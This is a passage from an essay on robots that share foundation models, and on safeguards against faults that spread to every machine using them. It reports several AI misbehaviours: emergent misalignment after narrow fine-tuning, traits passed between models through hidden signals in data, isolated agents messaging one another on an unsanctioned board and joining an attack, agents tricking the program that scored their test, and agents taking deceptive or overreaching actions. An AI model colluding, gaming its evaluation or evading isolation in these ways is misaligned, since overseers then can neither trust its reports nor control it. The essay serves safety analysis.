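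The result closest to robots is in Gulati and Raval's *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026). They fine-tuned a Gemma 3 model, the same size as π0.7's backbone, on pictures of faces paired with racist answers. Another model rated its answers to general questions about other pictures from 0 (harmless) to 100. The average score rose from about 1 to 71, and it reached 39 when only a tenth of the training examples were harmful. On questions without pictures, the score was 41, so a developer who tests a planner only with text could underestimate the problem.

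The score of 71 overstates how badly the model usually behaves, because Gulati and Raval counted the worst of three answers to each question. Some of the test pictures presumably showed people, which would also make it easy for the racist answers to reappear. Fine-tuning the model again on harmless examples reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

None of this makes the affected models pursue a goal. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed". A planner with this problem might give dangerous advice in one kitchen and an insulting answer in another, without working towards any single goal. All robots that used it would share a bad tendency, which could be serious even without a shared goal.

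A company could cause this by accident, for example by fine-tuning a planner on records of warehouse work in which the plans regularly skip a safety check without saying so. Those plans would resemble the insecure code, because the user expects a proper job and gets a worse one without being told. The planner might then produce careless plans for other work too, or it might learn only to skip that check.

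### Subliminal learning

A tendency can also pass between models through data that seems unrelated to it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a language model to prefer owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except numbers and punctuation, and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the result. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. They call the effect subliminal learning.

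Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. The teacher was GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code, and the researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. About 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate for students of normal teachers.

The effect depends on a shared starting model. It failed when teacher and student came from different base models, apart from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly began from the same weights. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, explain why with a short calculation. Let *θ* be the weights from which both models start, and let the teacher's weights be *θ* + *εu*, where *u* is the direction in which its training moved it and *ε* is the distance. If the student's training changes its weights by *δ*, its squared distance from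 the teacher changes by

‖*δ*‖² − 2*ε*(*δ* · *u*)

The term *δ* · *u* measures how far the student has moved in the teacher's direction. Suppose *ε* is 1 and the student takes a step of length 0.2, of which 0.15 is in that direction. The result is 0.04 − 0.30 = −0.26, so the student is now closer to the teacher. Cloud and colleagues prove that, whatever data the student imitates, a small enough imitation step never points away from the teacher and almost always points at least slightly towards it. The proof requires the student and teacher to start with identical weights. The same weight usually has different functions in two networks that started differently, so a shift that means "owl" in one doesn't have that meaning in the other.

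Hatami and colleagues also found the effect in models that process pictures. Their teacher models learned to prefer one animal, then counted shapes in drawings and wrote numbers in a range that depended on the count. Student models trained on those drawings and numbers chose the teacher's preferred animal up to about 10 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The effect varied a good deal with the model and the animal.

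Students may pick up a subject from their teacher without picking up its attitude to that subject. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students of a cat-loving teacher made an image generator draw cats more often, but it made little difference whether the teacher loved or hated cats. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. If that is right, the risk is greatest for customers who adapt a model with LoRA. The theorem doesn't depend on LoRA, but it covers only one very small step of training.

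Most robot recordings come from human operators, who have no starting weights and so can't pass on a trait through subliminal learning. π0.7 is a more likely case because it also learned from movements that earlier π models produced. If those models started from the same Gemma 3 weights, they would meet the main condition for subliminal learning. The captions in Xiaomi's training data would be unlikely to pass on a trait this way unless the Alibaba model that wrote them started from the same weights as the robot model's backbone.

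No published study appears to have tested for emergent misalignment or subliminal learning in a robot. A test of subliminal learning would be fairly simple. Researchers could train one copy of a VLA to prefer red cups, record it opening drawers in scenes without any cups, and train a second copy on those recordings. They would then check which cup the second copy picks up when the instruction doesn't specify a colour.

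### Identical tendencies and coordination

Robots with identical tendencies may do the same thing at the same time without coordinating. If two arms at one counter both tend to clear the nearest cup, they may reach for the same cup and collide. To coordinate and take different cups, each arm needs some information about what the other is doing or will do. This could come through a channel such as a radio link, or from a common signal such as a plan, a clock or a mark on the wall.

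Sharing weights does not by itself let robots communicate. Two customers' robots can call the same planner over the internet without either receiving any information about the other. But developers are now adding ways for robots to communicate. Google says ER 2 can let different machines communicate and hand work to each other. In such a system, robots with the same tendency could act on it together, with a humanoid fetching what an arm cannot reach.

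According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, an August 2026 report by METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 OpenAI software agents meant to stay isolated exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined one attack. These agents were not robots. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents coordinating to trick the program that scored their test, so they had a common task as well as a way to communicate.

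### Imitation or shared objectives

One view is that robots with a shared model have only habits in common, because both imitation and RECAP train VLAs to reproduce recorded movements. The resulting robots grasp at missing bottles, throw away dishes when told to, and carry out harmful requests as readily as harmless ones. If the robots had an objective, at least some of this behaviour should be less likely. Even emergent misalignment, the most alarming of the language-model findings, produces scattered bad behaviour with no common aim. On this view, people who speak of shared goals are mistaking repeated movements for a purpose, and developers would do better to look for gaps in the recordings.

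Someone who expects robots to share objectives can accept all of this about VLAs, because the argument concerns planners, which need the VLA only to carry out movements. Planners already check results and retry failed steps, and developers are improving both abilities. The general models behind planners are increasingly trained on whether they finish a task, which may favour persistence over obedience. METR (2026) found in a June progress report that software agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks or appear to complete them. A planner with that tendency might send a robot past a barrier to reach the cup on the other side. Emergent misalignment was also more common in more capable models, so today's mild tendencies may not predict those of later planners.

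METR also knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents took egregious actions to gain long-term power. In the cases of overreach it found, the agents were trying to complete tasks that people had set. For now, the evidence from software better supports a shared tendency to go too far in completing a given task than an objective of the agents' own.

An experiment could distinguish between the two views. Researchers who suspect that a planner aims to get objects out of sight could put it in charge of an arm and a humanoid with unrelated VLAs. They would give the robots jobs that don't involve hiding anything, asking one to count the cups on a counter and the other to lay a table. They would then lock the cupboard that the robots normally use, with a kind of lock that doesn't occur in the training data. If the robots have only habits, they should keep trying the cupboard, stop,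 or return to their assigned jobs. If the planner has the objective, both robots should find other hiding places in ways that suit their bodies, and stop once a person has put the objects away. Replacing the planner with an unrelated one while keeping the VLAs would show whether the behaviour came from the planner or the VLAs. Nobody appears to have published such a result for any robot.

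## What can stop a shared fault from reaching every machine

The developer's tests, the planner, the software that drives the motors, and the people who install updates can each stop a shared fault before it causes harm on a second robot. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares such safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, which all have holes but let an accident through only when the holes line up.

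Multiple safeguards help most when they miss different faults. If three safeguards each miss one fault in ten, independently of one another, one fault in 1,000 gets past all three. If two of them rely on the same model and miss exactly the same faults, one in 100 gets through. A safeguard that many robots share can also fail for all of them at once.

### Tests before release

Existing methods train VLAs purely for task performance, as *ShieldVLA* (2026) points out, and many tests count only whether the robot finished the job. A robot that knocks a kettle off the counter while putting a paper cup in the bin still counts as a success. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) adds a separate count of such unsafe successes to existing simulated tests. After each run, software checks the recorded movements for eight kinds of danger, such as a held object pressing too hard against furniture. The simulated scenes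 contain no people, so the benchmark does not test whether a robot can avoid them.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks focus on danger to people. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, ASIMOV-2.0. A language model turned reports from US emergency departments into 319 written scenes, each with an action that a robot might take. One report was about a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model being tested has to choose the most likely injury, judge its severity, and decide whether the action makes it more or less likely. People's answers to the same questions serve as the correct answers. Another 287 scenes are short generated videos, in which the model also has to find the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury.

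The remaining part of ASIMOV-2.0 consists of 164 generated images, and the correct answers depend on the robot's body. The prompt gives the body's limits, for example that each arm can carry 10 kilograms, that anything heavier needs both arms, and that the robot can't lift more than 20 kilograms. The model then has to point to the objects the robot may lift, and even one point on a forbidden object counts as a violation.

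In September 2025, the largest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic identified the likely injury in 92% of the written scenes on average. They did worse with videos, where the gap was 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. When tested on the limits of a robot's body, even the best model violated them in 38.6% of the images, and the worst did so in 75%. Models erred most often on limits set by the gripper's type or shape, such as where a simple clamp could hold an object without it twisting free. Models small enough to fit on a robot's own computer generally scored lower than large ones.

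Gemini 2.5 Pro helped write the benchmark's scenes, and other Google models made its pictures and videos. A hazard that these models rarely generate will therefore be missing from the test for every developer who relies on it.

In July 2026, Parada introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a planner that directs a VLA. It measures whether the planner refuses unsafe steps, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. The announcement gives no scores and refers readers to a separate safety report.

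How much we can infer about one robot body from a pass on another depends on what the test covered. The scene with the pill involves no particular robot, so a planner's score on it should apply about equally to an arm and a humanoid. But in the images with weight limits, a planner that respects a humanoid's 20-kilogram limit may still misjudge what a small arm can hold in a clamp.

The ASIMOV-2.0 tests don't measure how a VLA moves, because the answers are words or points on a picture. To assess movement, Google DeepMind ran safety tests of its on-device VLA on specific robot bodies and tracked measures such as collision rates. The company considers the risks of mobile robots and whole-body control outside the model's current scope, so the owner of a walking humanoid can conclude very little from those results, even if the humanoid runs the same base model.

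A planner's results also depend on what carries out its instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 2 scored 74% when a person steered the robot by remote control, 60% when a VLA controlled a real robot, and 43% when a VLA controlled a simulated one, according to a blog post by the software company eesel that copies figures from Google DeepMind's charts. A person can make up for a vague instruction in a way that a VLA often can't.

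### The planner's checks

Once a robot is at work, the planner can stop a bad step before the VLA receives it. It can refuse to pour bleach into a coffee machine, or ask which of two cups the user meant. According to Google, ER 2 halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work by itself once the area was clear.

Eesel lists these results from Google DeepMind's own comparison:

| Planner | Following safety instructions | Human proximity (1 metre) |
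|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

ER 2 is a large improvement on ER 1.6, which Google had released only in April 2026. But a planner that misjudges people's distance in seven cases out of 100 can't be their only protection. Google DeepMind said the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5 could stop when people entered the work area, but that this was not a guaranteed safety-rated system.

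The streaming version of ER 2 is also limited to one video frame a second, according to eesel. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second could be outside the 1-metre zone in one frame and touching the arm before the next.

The planner also can't catch the VLA's mistakes by checking the instruction. "Put the cup in the bin" is a safe instruction, but the VLA can cause harm by choosing the wrong cup. The planner might detect the wrong cup in the gripper, unless it shares the VLA's backbone and makes the same mistake.

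A shared planner can itself cause many robots to fail together. If an update made ER 2 worse at recognising people in wheelchairs, all the warehouse arms, hospital carts and humanoids that used it would have that weakness on the same day. Asking for help can fail in the same way, because a thousand robots that are uncertain about the same thing may all ask at once, as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco.

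One remedy is to take the final decision away from the language model. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) presents a design in which a planner proposes steps, but only conventional code can start a robot, after checking each step against written rules. The planner's prompt and the code take the rules from the same file, so their rules can't differ. In a simulated search for a victim, the code kept a small ground robot waiting until a drone had reported a sighting and the report had passed a check. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, lists a similar system called Safety Chip, which blocks actions that break rules about order and timing, then prompts the planner to try again.

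Written rules are only as independent of the planner as the information they use. The rules in *VASO* (2026) cap a drone's altitude and speed, and require a ground robot to stop whenever it observes people. An altimeter is enough to enforce the altitude limit. The rule about people depends on something recognising them, and if that is the planner's own vision, the rule will fail whenever the planner misses someone. The two machines have separate lists of rules, so a badly chosen number in the drone's list won't affect the ground robot.

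### Limits on force, speed and distance

Low-level controllers can limit harm without recognising anything in the scene. Suppose a VLA misjudges depth and tries to push the gripper through a cupboard door on which somebody is resting a hand. The gripper presses against the hand with 5 centimetres still to go. A simple controller of the kind that π0.7 uses then pushes with the force

F = Kd

where d is the remaining distance and K is a constant that engineers chose for that arm. If K is 1,000 newtons per metre on a light arm, the force is 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5-kilogram bag. If K is 10,000 on a heavy arm, the same command produces 500 newtons. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, gives a limit of 140 newtons for a trapped hand. A controller that caps the force at 100 newtons would keep both arms below that limit, although the command would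 be just as wrong.

A cap on the motors' force isn't enough by itself, because an arm that is already moving also has to lose its kinetic energy. If the hand behaves like a spring with stiffness k, an arm with moving mass m and speed v stops when all its energy, ½mv², has gone into compressing the spring. The peak force is then

F = v√(km)

The specification lists the stiffness of a hand as 75,000 newtons per metre. At 0.3 metres a second, an arm with 2 kilograms of moving parts would hit the hand with a force of about 116 newtons, and one with 15 kilograms would hit it with about 318. To stay under 140 newtons, the heavy arm would have to slow to 0.13 metres a second near people, while the light one could move at 0.36. The calculation leaves out padding and the push from the motors, but it shows why a single speed limit for every robot body would be either dangerous for heavy arms or needlessly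 slow for light ones.

Distance limits prevent contact altogether. A laser scanner can stop an arm when anything comes too close, whether or not a network classifies it as a person. The right distance depends on the robot's body, since a heavy, fast arm takes longer to stop. Stopping isn't always safe. A table-top arm can freeze, but a humanoid that cuts power to its legs will fall, possibly onto the person who triggered the stop.

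Some newer systems bring vision back into this layer. CORE, another system in *Towards Agentic Robots*, uses images to mark out safe regions and filters the controller's commands accordingly. This can prevent harm that a plain force limit would allow, but a filter that relies on images could share the blind spots of the models above it.

The controllers would not stop an arm from putting the china mug in the bin, because it can do so slowly and gently, well within every limit. For the same reason, they would not stop it from handing a child a cup of hot coffee.

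Controllers are mostly specific to one type of robot, so their faults stay local, but somebody has to set and test the limits for each body. Research on shared models has paid little attention to this work. Domae and colleagues placed none of their 21 groups of methods under safety and recovery, and they warn against concluding that the problem is solved.

### Staged updates and records

In a staged update, a few robots get the new checkpoint first and the rest get it only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a developer tries a checkpoint on 50 robots for two weeks, which gives 700 robot-days of use. If a fault appears on average once in L robot-days, the chance of seeing it at least once in n robot-days is about

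1 − e^(−n/L)

Releasing an update in stages catches common faults but misses most rare ones. A fault that appears once in 100 robot-days will almost certainly show up, but one that appears once in 10,000 has only a 7% chance of doing so. Raising that chance to 95% would take 30,000 robot-days, or about a month with 1,000 robots, and by then much of the fleet may already have the update.

The first group should also include every type of body, and preferably robots in kitchens that look nothing like the developer's. If all 50 are table-top arms running GR00T, they can't reveal a fault in the layers for a humanoid.

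Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose that robots qualify for independence through supervised work. Both work for Wybe Labs, which is putting forward its own certification scheme, and they describe their thresholds as proposals that have not been empirically validated. Each permission would cover one robot, one type of task and one site. To work in a care home with only conditional supervision, a robot would need at least 400 supervised hours there, with no more than one intervention caused by its own behaviour. At eight hours a day, that would take 50 days, in which the robot would have a 0.5% chance of encountering a fault that appears once in 10,000 days.

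The scheme also limits what a robot may do if its model keeps changing. A robot with a frozen model could reach the second-highest level of autonomy, but one that learns from the whole fleet would stay under supervision unless each site approves the updates. This would prevent faulty behavior learned in one kitchen from spreading to another without review. A near miss or minor injury automatically suspends the robot's permission. If the fault might be in the shared weights, suspending one robot's permission is not enough, and other robots with that checkpoint should stop the same task until someone has found the cause.

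When an update goes wrong, the operator needs to be able to restore the previous version. A company that runs downloaded weights can keep the old file with its normalisation constants and controller settings, but one that uses a hosted model depends on the host to keep the old version available. According to eesel, Google scheduled ER 1.6 to shut down on 31 August 2026, a month after ER 2's release. A customer who found a new fault in ER 2 in September could no longer have returned to ER 1.6, and would have been reluctant to anyway because ER 1.6 followed safety instructions poorly.

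A rollback or a warning can reach a robot only if someone knows the robot is affected. An owner's records would have to show each robot's checkpoint, the base model behind it, and that model's backbone. If Alibaba found a fault in Qwen3-VL, it would need NVIDIA's and Xiaomi's help to warn the owners of robots whose models are built on it, and those companies would need their customers' records. A gap at any of these steps is enough to leave a warehouse uninformed.

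### Running different models on purpose

An operator can also limit shared failures by using unrelated models on different robots. This protects against faults in one model's weights, but less well against gaps in training recordings that the models share. The LIBERO patches also show that the same attack can work on models from different developers.

The main drawback of training separate models for different groups of robots is that each model learns from fewer examples if the groups don't share their recordings. The Open X-Embodiment results suggest that the size of this loss varies widely. Pooling helped laboratories with small datasets but gave Google's mobile arm, which had plenty of its own recordings, no gain on familiar tasks. Robots that already have the most data therefore lose the least from separate training, while a small company with a new machine loses the most.

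A cheaper option is to keep one VLA and have a planner from another developer check its work. Two planners could also watch the same scene, and either could stop the robot. In the table above, ER 2 was wrong about human proximity in 7% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 17%. If all of these errors were missed people, and the two planners erred independently, both would miss somebody about 1% of the time. If GPT-5.6 Sol also missed everyone that ER 2 missed, the figure would be 7%, the same as with ER 2 alone. The overlap would be easy to measure by running both models on the same test. The robot would also stop unnecessarily more often, because a false alarm from either planner would stop it.

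### Standards and law

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its two parts, revised in 2025, cover physical matters such as collision forces, emergency stops and the space in which a robot may move. Eide and Holt note that the standard doesn't cover whether a robot can handle an ambiguous instruction or recognise when it should decline to act. An arm could still meet the standard after an update that made it throw away china mugs. A separate standard for robots that have to keep their balance is still in development.

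The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess machines in which a self-evolving machine-learning system performs a safety function. If a VLA moves the arm while a conventional controller handles the stopping, the VLA may not need that assessment. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep learned models out of their safety functions, which also makes those functions less likely to share the VLA's faults. The regulation also requires a log of updates to safety software, but the log doesn't have to show which VLA checkpoint a robot runs.

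The EU's AI Act adds stricter duties for systems it classes as high-risk. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review. The later date applies to AI in products that have their own EU safety laws. Until then, a robot maker's firmest duties come from machinery law.

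The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army could therefore put a VLA in a vehicle without meeting any of the Act's requirements, although the Act would cover a civilian version of the same model. The American Directive 3000.09 concerns the approval of autonomous weapons and doesn't require the supplier of a civilian base model to warn a defence company about a fault.

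Responsibility for acting is least clear when the flaw lies in a base model that others have fine-tuned. Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer has the main duty to correct or recall an unsafe machine. An owner can take on the manufacturer's duties by changing a robot's software in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee, if the change creates a new hazard that requires new protective measures. Fine-tuning a robot for a new job might sometimes qualify. The base model's developer doesn't make the robots, so the regulation doesn't directly require it to find those that use its weights.

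The AI Act reaches further up the supply chain, but it has gaps. It requires companies that supply components of high-risk systems to give the system's provider the necessary information and technical help, but it exempts those who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Developers of general-purpose models must document them for the companies that build on them. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines describe such models as ones that can generate language, images or video. That description probably covers a planner like ER 2 but not a VLA that outputs only movements.

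Developers also use their terms to pass responsibility to customers. In the model card for ER 2, Google DeepMind tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, including healthcare, transportation, and any other area where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Read literally, that rules out a kitchen arm that might break a mug. It certainly rules out hospitals, where Diligent Robotics claims its Moxi robots have made more than 1.25 million deliveries, according to Eide and Holt.

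Suppose the canteen's UR5e runs a fine-tuned copy of a public base model, and the developer discovers that the base model mistakes white china for paper. The developer can publish a warning and a corrected checkpoint. The company that fine-tuned the copy can retrain it, if the company still exists and has kept the recordings. The arm's manufacturer may not know which model its customer installed. Unless a contract makes one of them responsible for warning the canteen, the canteen may not learn of the fault until the arm drops a mug in the bin.
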